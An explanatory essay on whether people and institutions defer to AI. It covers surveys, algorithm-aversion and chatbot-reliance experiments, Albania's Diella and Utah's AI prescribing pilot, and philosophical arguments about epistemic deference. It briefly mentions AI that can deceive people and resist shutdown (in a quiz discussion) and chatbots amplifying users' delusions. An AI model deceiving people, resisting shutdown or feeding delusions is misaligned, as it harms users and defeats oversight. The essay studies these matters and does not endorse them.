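People may refuse to defer to AI because they doubt that it is better than a person, or because they want a person to decide even if it is. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Americans still rate AI as worse than people at the tasks Gallup has asked about since 2023, including driving a car and giving medical or financial advice. Even for helping students with homework, only 29% thought AI did better than a person.

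The Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 randomly selected US adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked them to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In that case, 81% said they would rather rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone, and 3% on the AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed the result to a lack of trust in AI. Another possible explanation is that people wanted the most accurate diagnosis. Respondents had to suppose only that the AI was more accurate than a human, not that it was more accurate than an AI and a human working together. A patient who cared only about accuracy could therefore have chosen both, hoping each would catch the other's mistakes, though whether such pairs do better depends on the task. So the 81% figure doesn't show that people would accept a less accurate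 diagnosis to have a human involved. The 14% who chose the human alone are stronger evidence of this, if they believed that the AI was more accurate.

People were even less willing to take a job in which an AI program would be their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing.

### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

The best-known evidence for deference comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that regularly surveys people in about 70 countries on AI. According to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project has also published figures of 50% and 38%, and writers often treat all three as one finding.

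Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an account of the project's fourth round, reports that 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. In a separate rating, 28% trusted elected officials to do so, so participants don't seem to have compared the two directly. By subtraction, at least 30% trusted their chatbot but not their officials. These totals don't show how many people trusted chatbots more, because someone can trust both but one more strongly.

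The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives the 50% as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interest. The figure seems to come from the same question as the 58%, but with about 3,000 responses pooled from three rounds in March, May and August 2025.

Across the same rounds, the project found that 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Only this figure comes from a direct comparison. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes "the global public" as consistently reporting that AI could do so, although more than six in ten participants did not agree.

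In the ninth round of its survey, the Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like to handle decisions in their community, only 3.7% chose to let an AI decide for them. Even if all of them were among the 36.6%, about nine in ten of those who thought AI could make better decisions still preferred some other arrangement.

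They were also reluctant to let another person decide for them, which just 8.4% wanted. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was to make the decision themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. For several kinds of public business, including local services and local tax spending, more people wanted help from AI than from a human.

The project also asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans do. Even so, 70.6% thought it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected, which is an argument about legitimacy. Some participants may also have doubted the premise, as people often do with hypothetical questions.

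### Who answered, and where

The Index's participants are not representative of the globe in the usual sense, although the Index describes them as a representative sample. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, the project works with Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. In the ninth round, 67% of participants were under 35, and most were urban and comfortable with technology. The project cautioned that the round was not a nationally representative opinion poll.

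People who do paid tasks online probably use chatbots more than other people do, and may trust them more. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll, only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Quinnipiac's question was about accuracy and the other was about a chatbot's loyalty, but the use of online workers probably explains part of the gap.

Respondents also don't want an AI to decide for them, and the same skew makes this result more convincing. If young, urban internet users don't want it, older people who rarely use a chatbot are unlikely to want it either.

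Comparisons between countries are much weaker. A round of 1,103 people in 69 countries averages about 16 people per country. In one of the 2025 rounds, agreement on a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. The project concluded that uniform global rules for AI will fail, but some of these regions probably had only a handful of participants, so a few different volunteers could have changed the results.

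The polls on prohibition were conducted only among Americans, so they can't show whether people in China or Europe would support a ban. An international treaty would need their governments' agreement.

### How opinion has moved

Americans' opinion of AI worsened in 2026 after improving in previous years. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Only 9% thought it did more good than harm, and about half thought it did equal amounts of both.

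Quinnipiac, which offered no "equal" option, found a steeper change. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so some of the increase may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed the same 1,241 people in February or March and again in June or July 2026, so differences between the two rounds don't come from sampling different people. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Views on AI itself changed little. The share who expected it to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are within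 the margin of error.

This rise is poor evidence of growing support for banning AI, because people who oppose data centres might object just as much to another heavy user of electricity and water, such as an aluminium smelter. Among the people in Quinnipiac's poll who opposed a data centre in their community, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use.

Views on the speed of AI have also been steady. In January, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February. AP-NORC found nearly the same share, 64%, in October, although AI had advanced a great deal by then.

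### Are there two camps?

Most people fall between enthusiasts who would defer to AI and opponents who would ban it, and what they support depends on the conditions. Smaller groups hold firm positions. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% wanted nobody ever to develop superintelligence and 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

The institute's own analysis makes the public look more divided than this. It classes 64% of adults as "not bought in" to developing superintelligence under current conditions and 16% as "bought in". The "bought in" group is 66% male, and 42% of its members use AI tools daily. But the "not bought in" group combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would allow it after proof of safety, and the two would disagree if there were such proof.

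Mixed feelings are common too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 35% of Americans were excited about AI and 80% were concerned, so at least 15% were both. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally.

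Heavy users of AI are more optimistic about it than non-users, but the two groups have fairly similar views on regulating it. Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to benefit the country, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. But 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and about six in ten of each group opposed new data centres nearby.

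It is unclear whether people who know more about AI are more cautious about it. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 72% of those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do were "not bought in", compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz counted it as correct to believe that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who already feared AI were more likely to get those questions right. Self-described experts were, if anything, more open to unrestricted development.

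If the camps were real, people should also give the same answers months apart. Annenberg measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second. It was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. These correlations are moderate, so many people evidently changed position. However, the correlation for how often people used AI was only 0.66, so some of the change may reflect how casually people answer surveys.

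Some evidence suggests that people's answers about particular uses of AI reflect a general attitude toward it. CBS News (2026) found in March that people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose military use of AI for analysis. This is only a tendency, so it is a weak basis for sorting people into camps.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to the AI Policy Institute's questions about keeping AI under control, differing by one to five points. They differed more in the AP-NORC poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

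Polls disagree about whether older or younger people are more negative about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, against 41% of those under 35. Fox News also found that older voters were more likely to think AI was moving too fast. But in the Gallup, Annenberg, AP-NORC and ABC polls, younger people were more negative. The first two polls surveyed voters, while the other four surveyed all adults. If that explains the difference, young Americans who don't vote are especially negative about AI, and politicians who study only likely voters will miss their views.

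## How far do people and institutions already defer to AI?

Hardly anyone in the polls wanted an AI to decide alone, but people don't always act on the views they give pollsters. Researchers therefore separate trust from *reliance*. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A person in a hurry may rely on a system she says she doesn't trust. To measure reliance, psychologists usually ask people a question, show them a machine's answer and record what they do with it.

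### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers long worried that people deferred to algorithms too little. Statistical formulas usually predict human behaviour better than experts do, yet people often prefer the expert. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried to find out why.

In the main task, participants played the role of business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same facts. In a practice round, some participants saw how accurate the model was, some saw how accurate they were, and some saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their bonus.

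The model forecast more accurately than people in all five experiments. Human errors were 15–29% larger in the business school task, and 90–97% larger when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat them. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.63 among people who had seen both the model's and human forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed between the two groups (2.70 and 2.66).

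Some loss of confidence was reasonable if participants had expected the model to be nearly perfect, but they were wrong to switch to a worse forecaster. In the first experiment, the model's estimates would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half of the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm had simply averaged 415 earlier guesses. Logg and colleagues then calculated how far each person had moved toward the advice:

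weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and moved to 153 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.45 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference in forecasts of which songs would be popular and which people would find each other attractive.

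The two papers are compatible, because the people guessing weights had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who hadn't seen any mistakes either, also chose the model more often than the human. *Algorithm Aversion* therefore doesn't show that people generally distrust algorithms, though it is sometimes cited as proof that they do.

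"Appreciation" is also a modest kind of deference. On average, people still gave more than half the weight to their own first guess, although an average of 415 guesses is nearly always better than one. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

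### What later reviews made of the conflict

A 2025 review in *Psychological Bulletin* pooled more than 82,000 responses from 163 studies that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human at the task and that the task did not require attention to an individual's circumstances. They tended to favour AI for detecting fraud and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

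This may help explain why so few people in the Quinnipiac poll would rely on AI alone to read a medical scan. A patient may accept that software is better on average but doubt that it is better for her.

The review relied on a group of coders to rate how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personal attention the task needed, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. This is a weakness because the original participants may have seen things differently. The article gives the example of a recruiter who considers résumé screening impersonal, while the applicants consider it very personal.

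Other reviews suggest that aversion to AI is mild and fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in judgments of how well AI performs. Aversion was also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial study conditions may account for some of it.

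The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice to AI advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only had to evaluate it.

In most of this research, people choose between a machine and another person. Chatbot users are usually choosing between asking the chatbot and working out the answer themselves, so more recent experiments have studied that choice.

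### A chatbot rigged to be wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people engage in "cognitive surrender". In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people answered a total of 9,593 questions.

The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

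Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and about equally often. Either way, it sounded confident and added a short explanation.

A third of the 359 participants in the first experiment had no chatbot, and they answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points, to 71.0%, when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 points, to 31.5%, when it was wrong. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 15 points.

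People accepted the AI's wrong answers 79.8% of the time in the study's first experiment and 73.2% of the time in all the data combined, which is why some reports of the study say 80% and others 73%. Both rates count only the questions on which a participant opened the chat and got a wrong answer. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on about 53% of the questions that the AI was set to answer incorrectly, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

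The chatbot also made people more confident. Participants who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, overall accuracy rose only from about 46% to 51%, roughly half the increase in confidence.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when its answers were correct and 12.1% of the time when its answers were wrong.

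The third experiment tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong chatbot answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers.

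| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without eliminating it. The table also supports a less optimistic reading. Payment and feedback helped people solve the puzzles whether or not they had a chatbot, but people who received both still scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than when working alone. In the control group, the gap was about 12 points. The difference between the two gaps may be due to chance, because each participant in the third experiment answered only one question without the chatbot. But there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from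 a wrong chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because the same participants received both.

### Were these people making a mistake?

GPT-4o normally gets easy puzzles right, and participants had no reason to suspect that someone had rigged it. If a participant knows she gets about half of these puzzles wrong and expects the chatbot to get nine in ten right, she will do better by accepting its answers than by trusting her own. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave says the goal is to help people benefit from AI when it is right without losing when it is wrong.

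The first two experiments therefore show that people often failed to catch an error they could have caught, but not that people trusted the chatbot too much in general. It takes a few seconds to work out that if the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20.

The third experiment is a better test of excessive trust, because participants who received feedback could learn that the chatbot was unreliable. They still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, though with only seven questions they had little time to learn.

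The acceptance figures may also include mistakes that people would have made without the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones people are already tempted to give, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. A participant who thought of ten cents, opened the chat and read "ten cents" counts as having surrendered, although the chatbot didn't change her mind. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so she may well have stopped checking at that point, but she had already made the mistake. The 14-point fall in accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 80% acceptance figure, because it compares people with the chatbot to people without it.

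Shaw and Nave also could not observe whether participants were thinking, so their data can't distinguish someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) offers some evidence that people don't read carefully. Its participants wrote more detailed responses and felt more confident when they relied on AI advice, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

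Other experiments still find too little reliance. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people received suggestions from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgment, even when they knew how good each adviser was, and they missed the most benefit with the best advisers. These advisers had known strengths and weaknesses, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave fluent explanations and had a familiar name. People may resist a source they know makes mistakes but accept one whose errors they have never noticed, which would also fit Dietvorst's results.

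### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people decline to answer when they don't know the answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the language model used in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

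In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. A replication found 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. People then answered "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. In one of the experiments, AI access cut the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

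Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants ten cents for a correct answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. Answering would therefore earn money on average only when a participant was more likely than not to be right. When the researchers reminded people of the payment before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 32% to 41% without AI, and from 2% to 8% with it. People also asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers. But they still said "I don't know" far less often when AI was available.

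Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used bad advice, because following good advice is usually sensible. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool therefore can't explain their results. This only partly answers the objection that participants were delegating sensibly, since they didn't know the researchers had picked a model that would fail. Three more advanced models, including GPT-5.5, got most of the other questions right but failed on the hardest one. A participant who had used such a model at home might reasonably have expected help. The experiments do show how completely an available answer can replace "I don't know". When a model's guesses sound confident, people have no cue to hesitate.

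### Does displayed reasoning make a model seem wiser?

Many models now show users a *chain of thought*, a series of steps before the answer, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display encourages people to defer to the models for bad reasons.

Lack and colleagues argue that text resembling a person's reasoning makes a model seem like something that thinks. People can then imagine giving it tasks that need judgment, which they would not give to a calculator. If they also believe the model is more intelligent or better informed than they are, they treat it as an epistemic authority. Lack and colleagues add that the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer, and that users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. They conclude that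 developers should actively discourage people from asking a model for its reasons.

Lack and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and they say explicitly that chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. The evidence they cite is suggestive at best. For example, they report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, but many of the others may have wanted only a rough answer.

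The recommendation also seems too strong. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, because a reader can check each step of a proof or a sum, as Go players do with an engine's predicted sequences. The danger of being misled is greater in fields such as medicine, where a patient usually can't tell a valid explanation from one that only sounds professional.

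### Albania's AI "minister"

Governments can defer to AI on behalf of everyone they govern. The most famous attempt is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as the world's first AI minister. Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption", according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how humans would oversee it.

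Rama's case for Diella was that it has no interests of its own. He told The New York Times that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). That is a serious argument in a small country where officials often know the bidders. It requires only that Diella be harder to bribe than an official, not smarter. But people still have to write the criteria for a tender, enter the data and maintain the software, and a bidder can bribe them instead.

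Diella had much less legal power than its title suggested. The BBC reported at the time that the appointment was symbolic, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18. The opposition Democratic Party called the move unconstitutional. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government would not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella. If officials can overrule Diella, it is an adviser with a minister's title, and whether the state defers to it depends on how often they overrule it.

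In January 2026, Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, accused Diella's backers of using it to hide embezzlement. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, then sued the government for €1 million in compensation. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant and expired on 31 December 2025. According to Ta Nea, a Tirana court allowed the case to proceed but refused to suspend Diella in the meantime. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit absurd.

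Rama was still defending the project a year after its launch. On 25 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That is a more modest claim than saying Diella would award every tender without corruption. Even so, to judge it, outsiders would need to know which decisions Diella influenced and how often officials rejected its advice.

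### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit in Utah

Utah has given an AI real authority, though less than Rama promised to. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

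Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Human oversight loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

In the first stage, the AI is formally an adviser. From the 101st patient onward, it makes the decisions, and a physician can only correct them afterwards. The state is trusting the AI more as evidence accumulates, much as a hospital does with a junior doctor.

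The rarer the errors, the less evidence 500 patients provide. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in ten, a physician would almost certainly see several in the first hundred. If the rate were one in a thousand, the physician would have a 90% chance of seeing none in the first hundred and a 61% chance of seeing none in all 500. This schedule would be far too short for a drug that occasionally kills people, but it is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes do little harm and patients can stop using the cream.

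The early stages also depend on physicians checking the prescriptions carefully. A physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the 81st less carefully, and the programme would record her agreement as evidence that the AI was right. Utah could test for this by deliberately including a few wrong prescriptions, much as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles.

### Chatbots as spiritual authorities

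A few people defer to AI on religious questions. In 2017 Wired reported that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to the worship of a godhead based on AI. The church, which was founded around a future AI, closed a few years later. Some people now treat existing chatbots as spiritual authorities.

Rolling Stone's *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (2025) describes several such cases. One woman's partner began by using ChatGPT to organise his schedule and came to believe it was giving him the answers to the universe. She said he would listen to the chatbot over her. Shaw and Nave mention the related danger that chatbots may amplify delusions in vulnerable users.

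Most religious use is probably much less dramatic. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI avatar of Jesus in a confessional booth for two months. The Guardian reported that more than 1,000 people talked to it, and that about two-thirds of the roughly 230 who gave feedback had found it a spiritual experience. These respondents were self-selected, since they chose both to enter the booth and to fill in a form. Having a spiritual experience also doesn't imply deference, as many people have one in front of a painting without treating the painting as an authority.

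There is little good evidence of how common such reverence is. The closest figure is from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. But that figure includes many people whose delusions had nothing to do with religion, and some who were ill before they used a chatbot. It also leaves out people who show no such signs but ask ChatGPT what God wants and do as it suggests.

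## When should people defer to a machine that judges better than they do?

Shaw and Nave found that people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers, but people can also lose accuracy by disagreeing with a source that is usually right. Philosophers developed an argument for deferring to such sources before chatbots existed. It is persuasive on factual questions but gives much less support to letting a machine rule people or tell them what is morally right.

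### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz devised the argument to explain why anyone should obey a political authority. Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in 2012, and *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys the debate that followed.

Raz argues that if a person knows that an adviser makes fewer mistakes than she does on some kind of question, she can match his record only by following him every time. She might instead form her own opinion first and then give his extra weight. Where that weight changes her mind, she makes mistakes only as often as he does, but where she keeps her own view, she makes them as often as before.

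Zagzebski concluded that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" for or against a claim, a position called the preemption view. In her account, the authority can be an object as well as a person, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

The argument therefore extends easily to AI, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the resulting view "AI preemptionism". He thinks it is especially tempting because some narrow systems never tire and lack certain human biases. He also says these systems are free of social and economic pressure, but this is less convincing because the companies that build them have to make money.

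Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption in a different way. An expert has usually considered everything a layperson knows about a question, so a layperson who adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict may count that evidence twice. Suppose someone ties a rope tightly around the equator and then makes it 12 metres longer. The rope would hover about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people feel sure it would still lie almost flat. That feeling gives them no reason to reject a mathematician's answer, because the mathematician knows that people have it and that it is misleading.

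### A worked example

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and an AI does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the person gets wrong. On 100 typical questions:

- both are right on 76 (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76);
- only the AI is right on 19 (0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19);
- only the person is right on 4 (0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04);
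- both are wrong on 1 (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01).

The person and the AI disagree on 23 questions, and she is right on 4 of those, or about 17%. If she always follows the AI, she gets 95 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she suffers the loss that Raz described, getting 87.5 right on average, halfway between the AI's score and her own.

Overriding the AI improves her accuracy only when her chance of being right in a disagreement rises from the usual 17% to more than half. If their errors are independent, that happens only on questions where she is right more often than the AI. Suppose a tenth of the questions concern her home town, and she is right on 99% of those while the AI is still right on 95%. When they disagree about the town, she is right about 84% of the time and should trust herself. Being right on 90% of the town questions would not be enough, because she would then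 be right in only about a third of the disagreements. Even at 99%, overriding the AI on exactly the town questions raises her overall score only from 95% to 95.4%.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | How often they disagree | How often the person is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 23% | 17% |
| AI is wrong only where the person is wrong too | 15% | 0% |
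| AI is wrong only where the person is right | 25% | 20% |
| AI's accuracy falls to 70%, with independent errors | 38% | 63% |

A person has less reason to override an AI that shares her mistakes. An AI that learned from human writing may repeat common human mistakes, and if it makes no others, she is never right when the two disagree. Even if the AI makes none of her mistakes, she is right in only a fifth of their disagreements, because the AI makes so few errors.

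Agreement between a person and the AI is also less reassuring when they share errors. An answer they agree on is wrong 1.3% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5.9% of the time if the person makes all of the AI's mistakes as well as her own.

The advice can reverse when a question falls outside the AI's tested range. If the AI's accuracy there drops to 70%, the person is right in 63% of disagreements and should override it. But she may not know the question is outside the range, and overriding makes sense only if she thought this more than 60% likely before hearing the AI's answer. A run of disagreements should make her suspect that the questions are outside the range, since the two disagree on 38% of questions there and only 23% inside it.

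### Lange's objections and his rule

Lange thinks preemption has the same faults with AI as with human experts, but that they are worse with AI. He worries that people will defer uncritically, because a system's excellent record may lead them to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Even human authorities overlook things. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet and flew off without explaining. Bocheński followed without knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his calculation.

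Another worry is that deference can entrench false beliefs. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected that people who grow up among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities, and that preemption then gives them no way to correct their beliefs. Lange adds that AI systems can shape what users see and believe without their noticing. Jäger answers Lackey that extremist leaders aren't authorities, because an authority must know better. This defends the definition of authority but, as he admits, it doesn't help someone who has picked the wrong authority.

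Lange also objects that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief, so that a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with the software's unexplained diagnosis no longer has any grounds she understands. But Grundmann points out that people still have the reasons they replace. The doctor can return to hers if she loses confidence in the software, even though she doesn't use them to settle this diagnosis.

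The objections about uncritical deference and entrenchment concern people who misjudge how reliable a source is. These objections are good reasons to check a system's record, but they give someone who has checked it little reason to prefer her own opinion.

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, in which the user adds the AI's output to her own reasons. He turns this into a rule with four conditions. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if:

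- the question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it;
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers. Lange thinks that few current systems have earned such deference, though some narrow medical-imaging programs come close after rigorous clinical testing.

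### Does the rule differ from preemption with exceptions?

If none of the four conditions holds, a user on Lange's account gives the AI's answer regardless of her own reasons, just as she would under preemption. Grundmann, who defends preemption, allows nearly the same exceptions. He says a layperson need not defer if she has evidence that the expert lacks, if the expert is judging outside his field, or if more than one answer to the question is rational. Jäger reports that Grundmann also lets laypeople reject a claim because other authorities dispute it. Grundmann should also accept evidence of recurring errors as a reason not to defer, since it casts doubt on whether the source is an expert.

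On yes-or-no questions, then, the two rules should nearly always give the same answer. But Lackey's total-evidence view differs, because she would sometimes let a layperson reject an expert's verdict just because it is obviously false. Lange's four conditions don't include a strong feeling that the AI is wrong.

The views could still lead to different degrees of confidence. In the worked example with independent errors, the AI is right 95% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when the person disagrees with it and almost 99% when she agrees. Someone who discards her own opinion will be 95% confident in every case. She will give the same answers, but she may not realize that a disagreement is a good reason to pay for a second scan. The total-evidence view has the advantage here. Grundmann could reply that a person whose errors are independent of the AI's must have some information the AI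 lacks, so his exception for unshared evidence applies. If he is right, the views also agree about confidence.

A layperson's opinion matters most when better judges disagree. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time consults two AIs that are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors. If the AIs disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the person's own opinion is her best guide.

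Lange's condition about unconsidered reasons is the easiest to abuse, because almost anyone can think of something an AI may have missed. Often the best response, which Lange also suggests, is to tell the AI about it and ask again. A nurse who knows that a patient has stopped taking his pills can add this to the record and then defer to the revised answer.

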